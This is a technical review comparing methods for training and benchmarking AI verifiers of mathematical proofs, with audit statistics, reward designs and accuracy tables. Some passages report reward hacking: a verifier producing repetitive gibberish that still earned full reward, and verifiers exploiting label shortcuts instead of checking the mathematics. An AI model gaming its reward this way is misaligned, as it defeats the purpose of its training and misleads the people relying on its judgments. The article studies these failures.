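Both olympiad results were at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. Shao and colleagues do not mention removing the 2024 contests from the problems they collected for training, so of the three tests, the 2025 olympiad is the least likely to have been in the training data.

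The team's experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind. The system beat Google's gold-medal model on the easier half but scored 61.9% on the harder half, where Google's model scored about 65%. By early 2026, Dang and colleagues had reached 87.6% on the harder half with the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 per problem. However, that score came from an automatic grader with reference solutions.

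The contest results are also the best available evidence about the verifier, because people judged proofs that the model had already approved. The system fully solved twenty contest problems, and all twenty proofs had passed their 64 checks. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own attempts. This is good evidence that passing all 64 checks is a meaningful sign that a proof of an olympiad problem is correct. But even if experts accepted every proof that passed, twenty successes are compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

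Two other results deserve much less weight because the system's own verifier graded the proofs. On 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its scores rose with more attempts to revise its proofs, and the proofs it rated highest scored well above average.

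DeepSeek had trained this generator to earn high scores from this line of verifiers and to predict those scores, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training. The grading also used a majority vote, among eight analyses for the in-house problems and 32 for the olympiad ones. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, a majority of eight will find it only about 1% of the time. The generator's lead over the other two models may well be real, since the contest results also support it, but the size of the lead reflects the grader as much as the proofs.

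## ProofVerifier: machine labels audited by people in samples

DeepSeek did not publish how often experts agreed with its automatic labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues at Peking University built their method in *Proof-RM* (2026) around measuring that agreement. Models labeled every proof, then people checked small samples and decided which batches of labels to trust. The team trained its proof verifier, ProofRM (short for "proof reward model"), on the batches that passed.

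### Slices with their own kinds of error

The problems came mainly from OlympiadBench (a collection of olympiad problems with solutions), the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the Putnam competition. Four models wrote proofs for them: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team prompted them in three main ways:

- to write a proof from the problem alone;
- to rephrase an official solution;
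- to fill in key steps that the team had masked in an official solution.

Reference solutions therefore helped to produce the proofs, but the models that labelled them saw only the problem and the proof.

A slice is a set of proofs with the same problem source, prompting method and generator model, such as Putnam solutions rephrased by GPT-5-mini. Each slice tends to have its own kinds of error. Proofs written from scratch often establish only one direction of an "if and only if" statement, or cite a theorem that may not exist. When a model fills in a step of an official solution, the surrounding text is correct, so errors in the step are harder to notice. In one example, two players take turns writing letters in a row of 2,000 squares, and the second player wins by setting a trap. The official solution shows how she sets the trap, but the model's version only asserts that she eventually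 can on such a long board.

If the labelling models overlook an error like this once, they will probably overlook it throughout the slice. Auditing by slice makes sense because thirty proofs reveal a lot about a thousand others made in the same way, but much less about a mixture of proofs made in different ways.

### Five votes, then three rounds of checks

DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The team instructed the models to check logic, calculation, completeness and notation, and to count a proof as correct only if it satisfied all four. The team kept a proof only if all five judgments agreed. This filter is stricter than DeepSeek's, which needs only a few confirmed reports of a flaw.

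People then checked a growing sample of proofs from each slice, with a minimum of 30 per slice. The sample covered about 0.5% of the slice in the first round, 1% by the second and 2.5% by the third. The required agreement between people and models rose from 75% to 80% and then 90%. The team discarded every proof in a slice that missed any threshold.

For a slice of 1,200 proofs, the three samples would contain 6, 12 and 30 proofs, and the models would need to match people on at least 5, 10 and 27 of them, respectively. The early rounds reject most very inaccurate slices after people have checked only a few proofs. If the models are right on only 60% of a slice, it has a 23% chance of passing the first round.

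A slice that just passes, with 27 agreements out of 30, has a stated lower bound of 79.1% at 90% confidence. The best estimate of the true agreement rate is 90%, but a sample of 30 can overstate it by chance. If the true rate for the whole slice were 79.1%, 27 or more agreements would occur one time in ten, and if it were lower, they would occur less often.

The calculation assumes 30 usable checks, which many slices did not have. Five accepted slices had only 22 to 27 proofs checked, and the agreement figures seem to leave out proofs on which the models disagreed. One slice passed with 14 agreements out of 15, for which the same bound is about 76%.

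It is unclear whether a slice with a fifth of its labels wrong is still worth training on. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), replacing up to 30% of the correct answers with wrong ones did little harm in most settings. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why errors mostly slow learning rather than prevent it, as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that training looked robust in one earlier experiment because some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, and that another experiment used random errors, whereas a fixed checker repeats its mistakes. These papers all study models that solve problems rather than verify proofs, but errors that cluster in slices are the repeated kind, so the warning deserves some weight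 here.

### What passed the audit

The team audited 30 slices and accepted 18, with a mean agreement of 94.3%. That is high compared with *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), where human graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs graded twice, though those included proofs on which models would have disagreed.

The average agreement is probably also a little too high. The team used the same checks to select the slices and to measure them, so slices that passed by luck raise the average. On the final test alone, which requires at least 27 agreements out of 30, a slice with a true agreement rate of 80% would pass 12% of the time, and one with a rate of 95% would pass 94% of the time. A fresh sample from the 18 accepted slices would avoid this bias.

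The final training set has 20,904 examples:

| Origin | Combinations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs written and labelled by models | 19 | 15,076 |
| Official solutions and student work | 8 | 4,339 |
| Deliberately worthless proofs, such as refusals | 1 | 1,489 |

The training set has 28 combinations, although only 18 slices passed the audit. It includes 17 of those 18, leaving out the Putnam solutions with steps filled in by GPT-5-mini, which passed with 95% agreement. It also includes two slices that are not in the audit results, both containing DeepSeek-R1's work on a separate group of OlympiadBench problems. Eight more combinations came from people: five groups of official solutions, plus student work in its original, reworded and translated forms. Two olympiad coaches had marked the student work. The last combination is the deliberately worthless proofs.

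The human checking took under 100 hours. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling the whole set by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours, and so report a twelvefold saving. They based the estimate on a separate set of 864 proofs, which four undergraduates labelled in about 90 hours, or roughly 100 hours per thousand proofs. They then halved that figure to allow for faster annotators. At 50 hours per thousand, however, all 20,904 examples would take about 1,050 hours, and the 15,076 that models labelled would take about 750. The saving on the model-labelled examples is therefore closer to eightfold, or about fifteenfold at the undergraduates' actual pace.

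The undergraduates also worked quickly. They spent ninety hours on 864 proofs, or just over six minutes per proof, and at least two people read each one, which leaves at most about three minutes per reader on average. That is very little time to find a subtle error in an olympiad proof, even for someone who has already read dozens of proofs of the same problem. If the audit went at a similar speed, people will have missed some of the same errors as the models, and those wrong labels will count as correct in the agreement figures.

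### What went wrong in the rejected slices

The audit was necessary because unanimous labels were less reliable in some slices than in others. They matched people's verdicts in about 562 of 657 checks (86%) across all thirty slices, but in only 72% of checks in the twelve rejected slices and 50% in the worst of those.

Five of the six slices of Gemini's proofs failed. In these, the models mostly erred by passing flawed proofs, which they did in about 18 of 27 disagreements with people. (This assumes that the published audit table groups proofs by the models' verdict, which is not explicit.) In the other seven failed slices, the models mostly made the opposite error, rejecting a proof that people considered valid in about 40 of 45 disagreements. For example, they unanimously rejected 13 of GPT-5-mini's rephrased USAMO solutions, nine of which people considered correct.

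The labelling instructions may explain some of these false rejections. They required a proof to state all definitions and theorems explicitly, but official solutions tend to be concise and omit routine steps. A model that follows the instructions literally will find fault with a good proof written in that style.

Proofs with filled-in steps failed the audit especially often, with seven of eleven slices rejected. This is a loss because they contain the subtle errors that most resemble human mistakes. The audit kept bad labels out of training, but partly by removing the proofs that models find hardest to judge. Three slices of this kind remain in the training set and supply 1,653 of its 7,003 flawed proofs.

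### Short answers and rewarded gibberish

The team trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all of which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They first trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the labelling models' analyses, but its reasoning got worse, apparently because it picked up their stylistic quirks. They then tried reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the label, and ran into two problems.

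The first was a bias in the length of the analyses. The training algorithm, GSPO, is related to the one DeepSeek used, and it divides each response's contribution to training by the response's length. Suppose the verifier writes two correct analyses of a proof, one of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and one of 9,000. Both get equal weight, so each token in the short analysis counts nine times as much as one in the long analysis. Over time, this favours short analyses, and the verifier began to make hasty judgments.

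For incorrect responses the bias is reversed, because training penalizes short ones more strongly. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why the two effects don't cancel out under GSPO. GSPO excludes parts of the data that would change the model too much, and most of the remaining data comes from correct responses.

An obvious alternative is to divide by the total length of all the responses, so that every token counts equally. But then the long analysis gets 90% of the weight. With this method, the verifier's analyses grew longer and began to go round in circles. The team settled on a mixture, with 60% of the first weighting and 40% of the second:

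| Weighting | Share of the 1,000-token analysis | Share of the 9,000-token analysis |
|---|---|---|
| By each response's own length | 50% | 50% |
| By total length | 10% | 90% |
| ProofRM's mixture | 34% | 66% |

This kept lengths stable for all three model sizes. The 60% setting is empirical, and there is no obvious reason it would suit another project.

In the other failure, some analyses degenerated into repetition, such as going over the required output format many times, but still ended with the right verdict. This often happens by chance because there are only two verdicts. The reward depended only on the verdict, so these analyses received full reward and training made such text more common. Within five to ten steps of the first signs, the output could become so incoherent that the reward fell almost to zero.

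To prevent this, a second model reads each analysis and looks for repeated phrases, loops, irrelevant text and conclusions given without reasoning. If it finds any, the reward is zero even when the verdict is right. The second model isn't shown the problem or the proof, because the mathematics could distract it. In one stretch of training it flagged between 0.6% and 2% of analyses, and more than 96% of about 50 flagged cases were faulty.

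The team also checked 50 analyses that the second model had not flagged, and 96% were fine. This suggests that about 4% of all unflagged analyses were faulty, which is at least twice as many as the model caught, but the sample is far too small for a precise rate. Catching a minority of the bad cases was apparently enough to stop the frequent collapses, perhaps because the worst gibberish is the easiest to spot.

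This fluency check is much weaker than DeepSeek's meta-verifier. An analysis that rejects the √2 + √3 proof on the grounds that √3 is rational would easily pass it and earn the full reward.

An example the paper presents as a success shows the effect. A proof reaches a contradictory inequality and continues anyway. The untrained model accepted the proof. ProofRM rejected it and identified the contradiction, but also reported "arithmetic errors" and unclear definitions without locating them. The verdict is right, but someone repairing the proof would have to work out which of the reported problems to take seriously.

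### Accuracy on new problems

The team's main test set has 238 proofs of 51 problems that were not used in training. People labelled every proof, including those on which the models disagreed. The table also gives results for 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, which other researchers collected and human experts labelled.

| Model size | Own test set, before training | After | Open Proof Corpus, before training | After |
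|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% | 76.8% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 79.0% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% | 82.4% | 70.2% | 81.3% |

On the team's own test set, the largest version clearly beat GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.5%), two of the three models that had labelled its training data. It could outperform them because it was trained on their unanimous verdicts, which are more reliable than any single model's verdicts.

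The outside test matters more because a proof's origin often predicts its label in the training set. All 3,688 official solutions in the training set are labelled valid, as are 94% of the OlympiadBench solutions that GPT-5-mini rephrased, but only 11% of the USAMO solutions that DeepSeek-R1 filled in. A verifier that recognised a proof's problem source and how the proof was produced, and always gave the more common label for that combination, would match about 80% of the training labels without checking any mathematics.

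Shortcuts like this do occur. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model that judged code was rewarded only for its verdicts, and 85% of its training examples were rejections. Its reward rose while its accuracy on other examples stayed between 56% and 58%. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* concludes that current models often reward style or procedure over mathematical validity.

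Recognising the combination would help much less on the Open Proof Corpus, where different methods produced the proofs. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 11 points there, slightly more than on the team's own test, so most of its improvement is probably real. Yang and colleagues also report supporting results on ProofBench, a set of expert-scored proofs from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, 2026). They report similar support from proofs in the style of research papers, textbooks and online forums.

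Expert labels still did better where a comparison is possible. The Open Proof Corpus trained an 8-billion-parameter model on some of its roughly 5,000 human-labelled proofs, which raised the model's accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%. ProofRM's 8-billion-parameter version started from about the same level and reached 75.7% with four times as many examples. The comparison favours the expert labels, though, because the Open Proof Corpus model trained on proofs of the same kind as those in the test.

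### The proofs that unanimity removes

People checked 861 proofs in the audit, but the agreement figures cover only 657, presumably because the models disagreed on the other 204. If so, the unanimity rule discards nearly a quarter of all proofs before slices are considered.

The remaining labels are less certain than five matching votes suggest. Suppose five judges are each right 75% of the time, about the level of GPT-5-mini and Gemini on the test set, and err independently. They would agree on only 24% of proofs, and fewer than one in 200 of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. The actual votes agreed on about 76% of proofs, and people disputed 14% of the unanimous verdicts. The votes clearly share many errors, as expected when three of the five come from one model.

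Using more varied or stronger models would help less than expected, because their mistakes overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from three companies that were each right more than 90% of the time on general preference questions. The judges made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, found that four frontier models all mislabelled the same 26 of 200 proofs.

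The discarded proofs are also likely to be the more instructive ones. As with DeepSeek's verifier, the model being trained learns nothing from a proof when all its sampled responses earn the same reward. *JURIST* (2026) measured this for small models that judge code. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter judge was right in all eight attempts on 67% of easy problems and 31% of hard ones. A proof on which five strong votes agree is more likely to be easy for the model being trained. Many unanimous proofs must still have been hard enough for it to learn from, because its accuracy rose.

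Expert labels would add most where the models disagree, because there the models provide no usable label. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) applies this principle to labelling large collections of text by directing experts' effort to the disputed cases. Yang and colleagues had human labels for the disputed proofs in their sample but used them for testing. They report no comparison of training with and without such proofs, so the effect of leaving them out is unknown.

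### Proofs from a new generator

An audit result applies only to proofs made in the same way as the sample, because results vary widely between slices. Changing the source of the problems was enough to change the outcome for GPT-5-mini's rephrased solutions, which passed with 95% agreement for OlympiadBench and failed with 67% for USAMO.

This becomes a serious limitation once a verifier's score serves as a reward, because the generator's proofs then become less like any of the audited samples. Yang and colleagues ran an easier test, in which the verifier picked the best of 48 finished proofs for each of 18 recent competition problems. The 8-billion-parameter version chose better than the model it started from, and matched or beat some leading commercial models. But none of the proofs came from a generator trained with ProofRM's score as its reward.

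The team could treat each new version of a generator as a new slice. Thirty checks at six minutes each take three hours, which is short enough for the team to repeat the audit throughout training. However, the team can only use an audit to accept or discard labels. If a new generator's slice fails, as five of Gemini's six did, the verifier would have no training data for the proofs it misjudges, and people would have to label those proofs themselves.

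## AdvancedMathBench: experts mark every flaw and its severity

ProofVerifier's team discarded the proofs on which its models disagreed. In July 2026, a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory instead sent disputed proofs to experts with PhD-level training in mathematics, who wrote something close to a referee's report on each one.

Kong and colleagues needed these reports for AdvancedMathBench, a pair of tests. ProverBench measures how well models write proofs. It has 200 undergraduate problems and 45 harder ones, mostly from doctoral qualifying exams, graduate textbooks and a contest for university students. VerifierBench measures how well models check proofs, using 888 finished model-written proofs. The team also trained its own verifier to grade the ProverBench attempts, since experts would have taken far too long to grade them all.

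### What an expert writes down

The expert reads the whole proof, which comes divided into numbered steps, and records:

- a comment on which parts work, which fail and why;
- the step with the first fatal error, if there is one;
- any steps with recoverable errors before that point;
- suggested corrections.

A fatal error, such as proving only one direction of an equivalence, breaks the whole argument. A recoverable error is a local flaw that a small correction would fix, such as a slip in notation. Experts don't have to list errors after the first fatal one, since the argument has already failed.

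One published example shows why marking only the first error isn't enough. The problem is to prove that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof shows that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle. In step 5 it mixes two conventions about which side of the curve a vector points to, which can give a wrong sign. This is harmless, because the curvature is constant with either sign. But in step 9 it concludes that the circle is the shortest curve without having shown that a shortest curve exists.

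That gap is fatal because the same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. Squaring any whole number above 1 gives a larger one, so only 1 could be the largest. The argument fails because there is no largest whole number.

If the expert had marked only the first error, the label would be step 5. A verifier that flagged only the sign error would match that label, and training would penalise a verifier that skipped the sign error and flagged the missing existence proof.

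The same laboratory had used first-error labels seven months earlier. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 labelled solutions, each read by three experts. They reduced the problem by telling experts to ignore flaws that two or three sentences could fix. Under that rule, the label for the circle proof would probably be step 9. But the label would omit the sign error, and a verifier that correctly named step 5 as the first error would lose reward.

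AdvancedMathBench has only about 2,000 training labels, and its protocol requires further discussion only when an annotator is unsure. Nobody has compared the two kinds of label on the same model and test, so it isn't clear which is more useful per hour of expert time.

The experts also saw several model-written assessments of each proof and were told not to trust them. The assessments save time, but they create the same risk of missed flaws as DeepSeek's lists.

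The severity of an error doesn't change the verdict. Under the annotation guide, a recoverable error need not invalidate a proof, but the team's scoring rules count a proof as correct only if it has no marked errors of either kind. A proof with one slip in notation therefore counts as incorrect, like the circle proof. The team uses severity only when grading the verifier's reasons.

### Choosing proofs by disagreement

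Experts' time is wasted on proofs that the verifier already judges reliably. To find the others, the team had Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the laboratory's own model and the one they later trained, check each proof several times. They measured the disagreement by its entropy. If the outcomes are simply "accept" and "reject", and a share $p$ of the passes accepts the proof, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

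With eight passes, a four-to-four split has an entropy of 1, a seven-to-one split about 0.54, and a unanimous verdict 0. The team removed problems whose proofs were consistently accepted across passes, removed proofs that were trivial to judge, and sent plausible but disputed proofs to the experts. For the training set, they also had models revise their proofs over several rounds, which tends to leave subtler errors.

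Disputed proofs also suit reinforcement learning, which needs responses that earn different rewards. But choosing proofs by disagreement misses any flawed proof that every pass accepts. The entropy of its verdicts is 0, the same as for an obviously valid proof, so no expert sees it.

In OPV, Wu and colleagues spent 80% of the annotation budget on the most disputed solutions and 20% on a random sample of those where the passes mostly agreed, so that experts could correct some confident mistakes. Kong and colleagues describe no such sample for AdvancedMathBench. Adding one would cost little, and it matters more as the verifier improves, because the errors that remain are increasingly ones it makes consistently.

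### Comparing the analysis with the expert's notes

DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge on its own whether a reported flaw is real. Here the meta-verifier has the expert's notes, and its instructions forbid regrading the proof. It only checks whether the verifier found the same errors as the expert, in the same steps and for the same reasons. Its rating is the training reward. For the circle proof, the rewards would be roughly as follows.

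| What the verifier reports | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The missing existence proof and the sign error | Exact match | 1 |
| Only the missing existence proof | Basic match | 0.75 |
| Only the sign error | Poor match | 0.5 |
| Only an invented flaw | Poor match | 0.5 |
| No flaw | Wrong verdict | 0 |

The meta-verifier is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and it agreed with human experts on 96.7% of these comparisons. Without notes, the same model is a poor verifier, rejecting only 38.7% of the invalid proofs on VerifierBench. The notes give the model a task it can do well, which is probably the strongest argument for collecting them.

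With the notes, the meta-verifier can also penalise missed flaws, which DeepSeek's cannot.

The reward is more lenient than DeepSeek's in another respect. A verifier that rejected the √2 + √3 proof because "√3 is rational" earned nothing under DeepSeek's product, but here it would still earn 0.5 for the right verdict.

Training treats the experts' notes as correct even when they are wrong. If an expert overlooked an error and marked the proof correct, a verifier that finds the error gets no reward. This is a real risk with strong models, since Huang and colleagues found many critical errors that human graders had missed.

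### Turning flawed proofs into valid ones

Proofs that the verifier judges inconsistently tend to contain errors, so the experts label most of them invalid. Training on these labels can make the verifier reject too many proofs.

Suppose a share $f$ of the training proofs is invalid. Under the rewards in the table, a verifier that accepts every proof earns $1-f$ on average, while one that rejects every proof for invented reasons earns $0.5f$. Rejecting everything therefore earns a higher average reward once $f$ exceeds two thirds. A real verifier does more than guess, but the same arithmetic applies whenever it is unsure about a proof.

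The team therefore needed valid proofs, preferably ones that were hard to tell from the invalid ones. They asked the models that had written the flawed proofs to revise them using the experts' suggested corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 then checked the revisions, and about 1,200 passed. Even if all 2,000 expert-labeled proofs were invalid, adding the repaired proofs would lower the invalid share to 62.5%, below the level at which a verifier benefits from rejecting every proof without checking it.

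A repaired proof also addresses the same problem as the flawed original and shares much of its text, so the verifier gains little from recognising a style. Style was a more useful clue with the official solutions in ProofVerifier's training set, because all of them were valid.

The weak point is that the repaired proofs were labeled automatically, with no expert judging them. The experts' notes may also leave out errors after the first fatal one, so a model could follow every suggestion and still produce an invalid proof. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting accepted 27% of the invalid proofs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 29%. If their mistakes were independent, both models would accept the same invalid proof about 8% of the time. Models' mistakes overlap, so the true figure for proofs that difficult is probably higher. Some of the 1,200 proofs labeled "valid" are presumably still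 flawed.

### All eight passes must accept

The finished verifier checks each proof eight times, and the team accepts the proof only if it passes every check. Kong and colleagues took this method, called pessimistic verification, from Huang and colleagues.

The rule catches more flaws but also rejects more valid proofs. When Huang and colleagues tested their pessimistic method with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad proofs, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from about 66% to 82%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

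That test used a progressive version of the rule, in which the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a flaw. When Gemini 3 Pro used these checks to revise its answers to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 22 points out of 42, compared with 17 when it used twelve readings of the full proof. The progressive checks also used a quarter fewer tokens. Kong and colleagues used the plain version, with eight readings of the full proof.

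On 94 held-out proofs, the rule raised the verifier's rejection of invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered its acceptance of valid ones only from 81.4% to 79.4%. Both changes are much smaller than they would be if the eight passes were independent. In that case, the verifier would have accepted $0.814^8$, or about 19%, of valid proofs, and fewer than one in 100,000 invalid proofs instead of 15%.

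So the passes must agree nearly all the time. The trained verifier usually either detects a flaw on every pass or misses it on every pass, so repeating the check changes little. NVIDIA's verifier, by contrast, rejected most correct proofs under the same rule. With a more consistent verifier, pessimistic verification wrongly rejects fewer additional proofs but also catches fewer additional flaws.

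Other projects use different acceptance rules. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 votes favor it. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) requires three of four votes, but its graders also see the true proof. If each review has an independent 20% chance of catching a flaw, a two-of-three rule accepts the flawed proof 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single review. Requiring eight reviews to all accept the proof would lower the rate to 17%.

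The number of rejections needed to fail a proof can also be adjusted. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) caps the share of valid proofs wrongly rejected and looks for the threshold that rejects the most invalid proofs within that cap. This seems more sensible than fixing the rule in advance, though it requires some proofs with trustworthy labels. The paper's experiments use the same proofs to choose the threshold and to evaluate it, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new proofs.

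### How much did the notes help?

Kong and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and tested each version on the 94 held-out proofs. They summarize the results with balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates. It is low if either rate is low, so a verifier can't score well by accepting everything. In the last column, a rejection counts only if its reasons also match the expert's.

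| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1 with matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 | 54.9 |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 | 59.5 |
| Rewarded for reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 | 62.6 |
| With more expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 | 72.2 |
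| All eight passes must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 | 73.9 |
| *GPT-5.5, highest setting* | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 | 61.6 |

The verifier's final score of 82.1 is well above GPT-5.5's 70.6, which is impressive for a model with 35 billion parameters. But the test is very small. The final percentages are consistent with the verifier accepting 27 of 34 valid proofs and rejecting 51 of 60 invalid ones. With so few proofs, its true acceptance rate for valid proofs could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%, and its true rejection rate for invalid ones from 74% to 92%.

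On their own, the additional expert labels made the verifier worse on balance, because it learned to reject more proofs, both correct and flawed. The repaired proofs added almost 13 points.

The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of this result came from the experts' corrections. The repaired proofs brought in the experts' knowledge of how to fix each flaw, and they also gave the training set many more valid proofs. Perhaps 1,200 valid proofs from any source would have worked nearly as well. An inexpensive way to find out would be to train on the same number of valid proofs that nobody had repaired.

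The evidence for rewarding reasons is cleaner, since only the reward changed, but the gain was small. The ablations don't test the two most distinctive features of the labels, because the team trained no version on first-error labels or on notes that left out severity. The case for whole-proof annotation therefore rests on the good argument about the circle proof, and the team hasn't measured how much such annotation matters.

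When the finished pipeline grades ProverBench, it gives the verifier a reference solution, so the 82.1 probably doesn't show what the verifier can do on unsolved problems, which have no reference. Wu and colleagues' results for OPV give a rough idea of the difference, though on easier mathematics. Their trained verifier did moderately worse without a reference. It reached the right verdict on 83.1% of solutions, down from 87.2%, and located the first error exactly in 71.9% of cases, down from 78.9%.

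### Eleven configurations on 888 proofs

The models tested on VerifierBench got no reference solution. These four of the eleven configurations show the range.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for matching reasons | Balanced F1 with matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
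| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score, 65.1. Across all eleven configurations, requiring matching reasons lowered the average true negative rate by 12.3 points.

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof but also most of the invalid ones, so its approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught far more errors but wrongly rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs. Skill at writing proofs doesn't explain this difference, because Claude scored higher at writing undergraduate proofs (59.0% against 54.0% on ProverBench).

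These scores date from July 2026, and no VerifierBench scores for newer models seem to have been published by early December. An unrelated test also called *VerifierBench* (2026), for programs that check the work of AI agents, came out in October, and its results are easily mistaken for an update. An early abstract from Kong and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 scores of 75.8 and 66.1 on an earlier version of ProverBench with 296 problems, but the current scores are 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the doctoral ones.

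Some of the errors on VerifierBench are disagreements about strictness. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected, and in 94 cases the reason was inconsequential, such as an omitted routine step. Among 112 flawed proofs that it had accepted, the most common missed flaw was an unjustified leap in the reasoning (51 cases), which is a serious failure. But in 11 cases the mathematics was correct and the proof had only cited the wrong earlier step. A verifier can thus lose points both for rejecting a proof over a minor issue and for missing a trivial slip, and a model without access to these experts' labels can only estimate how strict they were.

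The team also chose VerifierBench's proofs for being hard to judge, so models should do better on ordinary ones, and ProverBench gives a hint of how much better. The team's verifier accepted 15% of the invalid held-out proofs. If it accepted the same share on ProverBench, a model that never wrote a valid proof would score about 15%. But gpt-oss-120b scored 2.2% on the doctoral problems, so the verifier must have accepted very few of its invalid proofs, perhaps because a weaker model's mistakes are easier to see.

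## ScalePRM: labels from repeated machine checking alone

AdvancedMathBench's verifier learned from about 2,000 expert reports, whereas *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, first posted in December 2025) used no expert labels for training and no known answers. It trains a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution. Researchers use such models to rank solutions or as a reward in training. Step labels are expensive to collect from people, and PRM800K, the most widely used set, has 800,000 of them but covers only 12,000 problems. The usual automatic labeling methods need the correct final answer, so they don't work on problems that nobody has solved.

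### Sixteen checks and a vote

Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems. Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, checked every solution 16 times. In each check, it marked every step as correct or incorrect, gave reasons, and finally judged whether the answer was correct. The majority mark on each step became its label.

Here is a small example with five checks instead of sixteen. The problem is to compute 16/64 + 3/4, and the solution has three steps:

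1. Cancel the 6s, so 16/64 = 1/4.
2. 1/4 + 3/4 = 4/4.
3. 4/4 = 1.

The answer is right, but step 1 is nonsense. (The same trick would turn 16/62 into 1/2.) Suppose the checks come out like this:

| Check | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | incorrect | correct | correct | yes |
| B | incorrect | correct | correct | yes |
| C | incorrect | correct | correct | yes |
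| D | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| E | correct | incorrect | correct | no |
| **Majority** | **incorrect** | **correct** | **correct** | **yes** |

Step voting labels step 1 incorrect and rejects E's mistaken objection to step 2. Training also requires reasons for the labels, so the procedure randomly picks one of the checks that match the majority on every step, here A, B or C.

The team also tried voting on the whole solution, which uses only the last column. This method picks at random from the four checks whose verdict was "yes". One time in four it would pick D, which would train the process reward model to accept cancelling digits.

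Alternatively, the model can write one check, criticise it and merge the two into a revised check. This takes three calls instead of sixteen, but the same model writes both the check and the criticism, so whatever led it to accept step 1 may also affect its criticism.

DeepSeek's labelling rule avoids majority votes among passes because such votes discard flaws that only a few passes find. In the earlier example, only three of sixteen passes found the false sentence in the √2 + √3 proof, so step voting would have labelled that sentence correct. Step voting makes sense for routine calculations, where most passes detect a real error, but much less sense for subtle gaps in proofs.

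### Results on ProcessBench

ProcessBench tests verifiers on 3,400 model-written solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error. The problems range from grade-school to olympiad level. A verifier has to identify the earliest wrong step or declare every step correct. As with balanced F1, a verifier scores low if it does badly on either flawed or sound solutions.

The team trained two versions of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of labels, one that only marks the steps and one that also writes out its reasons.

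| How the team made the labels | F1, marks only | F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check by a model that saw the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Step voting came first in both columns, but the differences between the better methods are small relative to the sampling error, which is about one point for a single score on a test of this size. GPT-4o scored 61.9, but it was already an old model, and Rahman and colleagues compared their models only with others that don't reason at length before answering.

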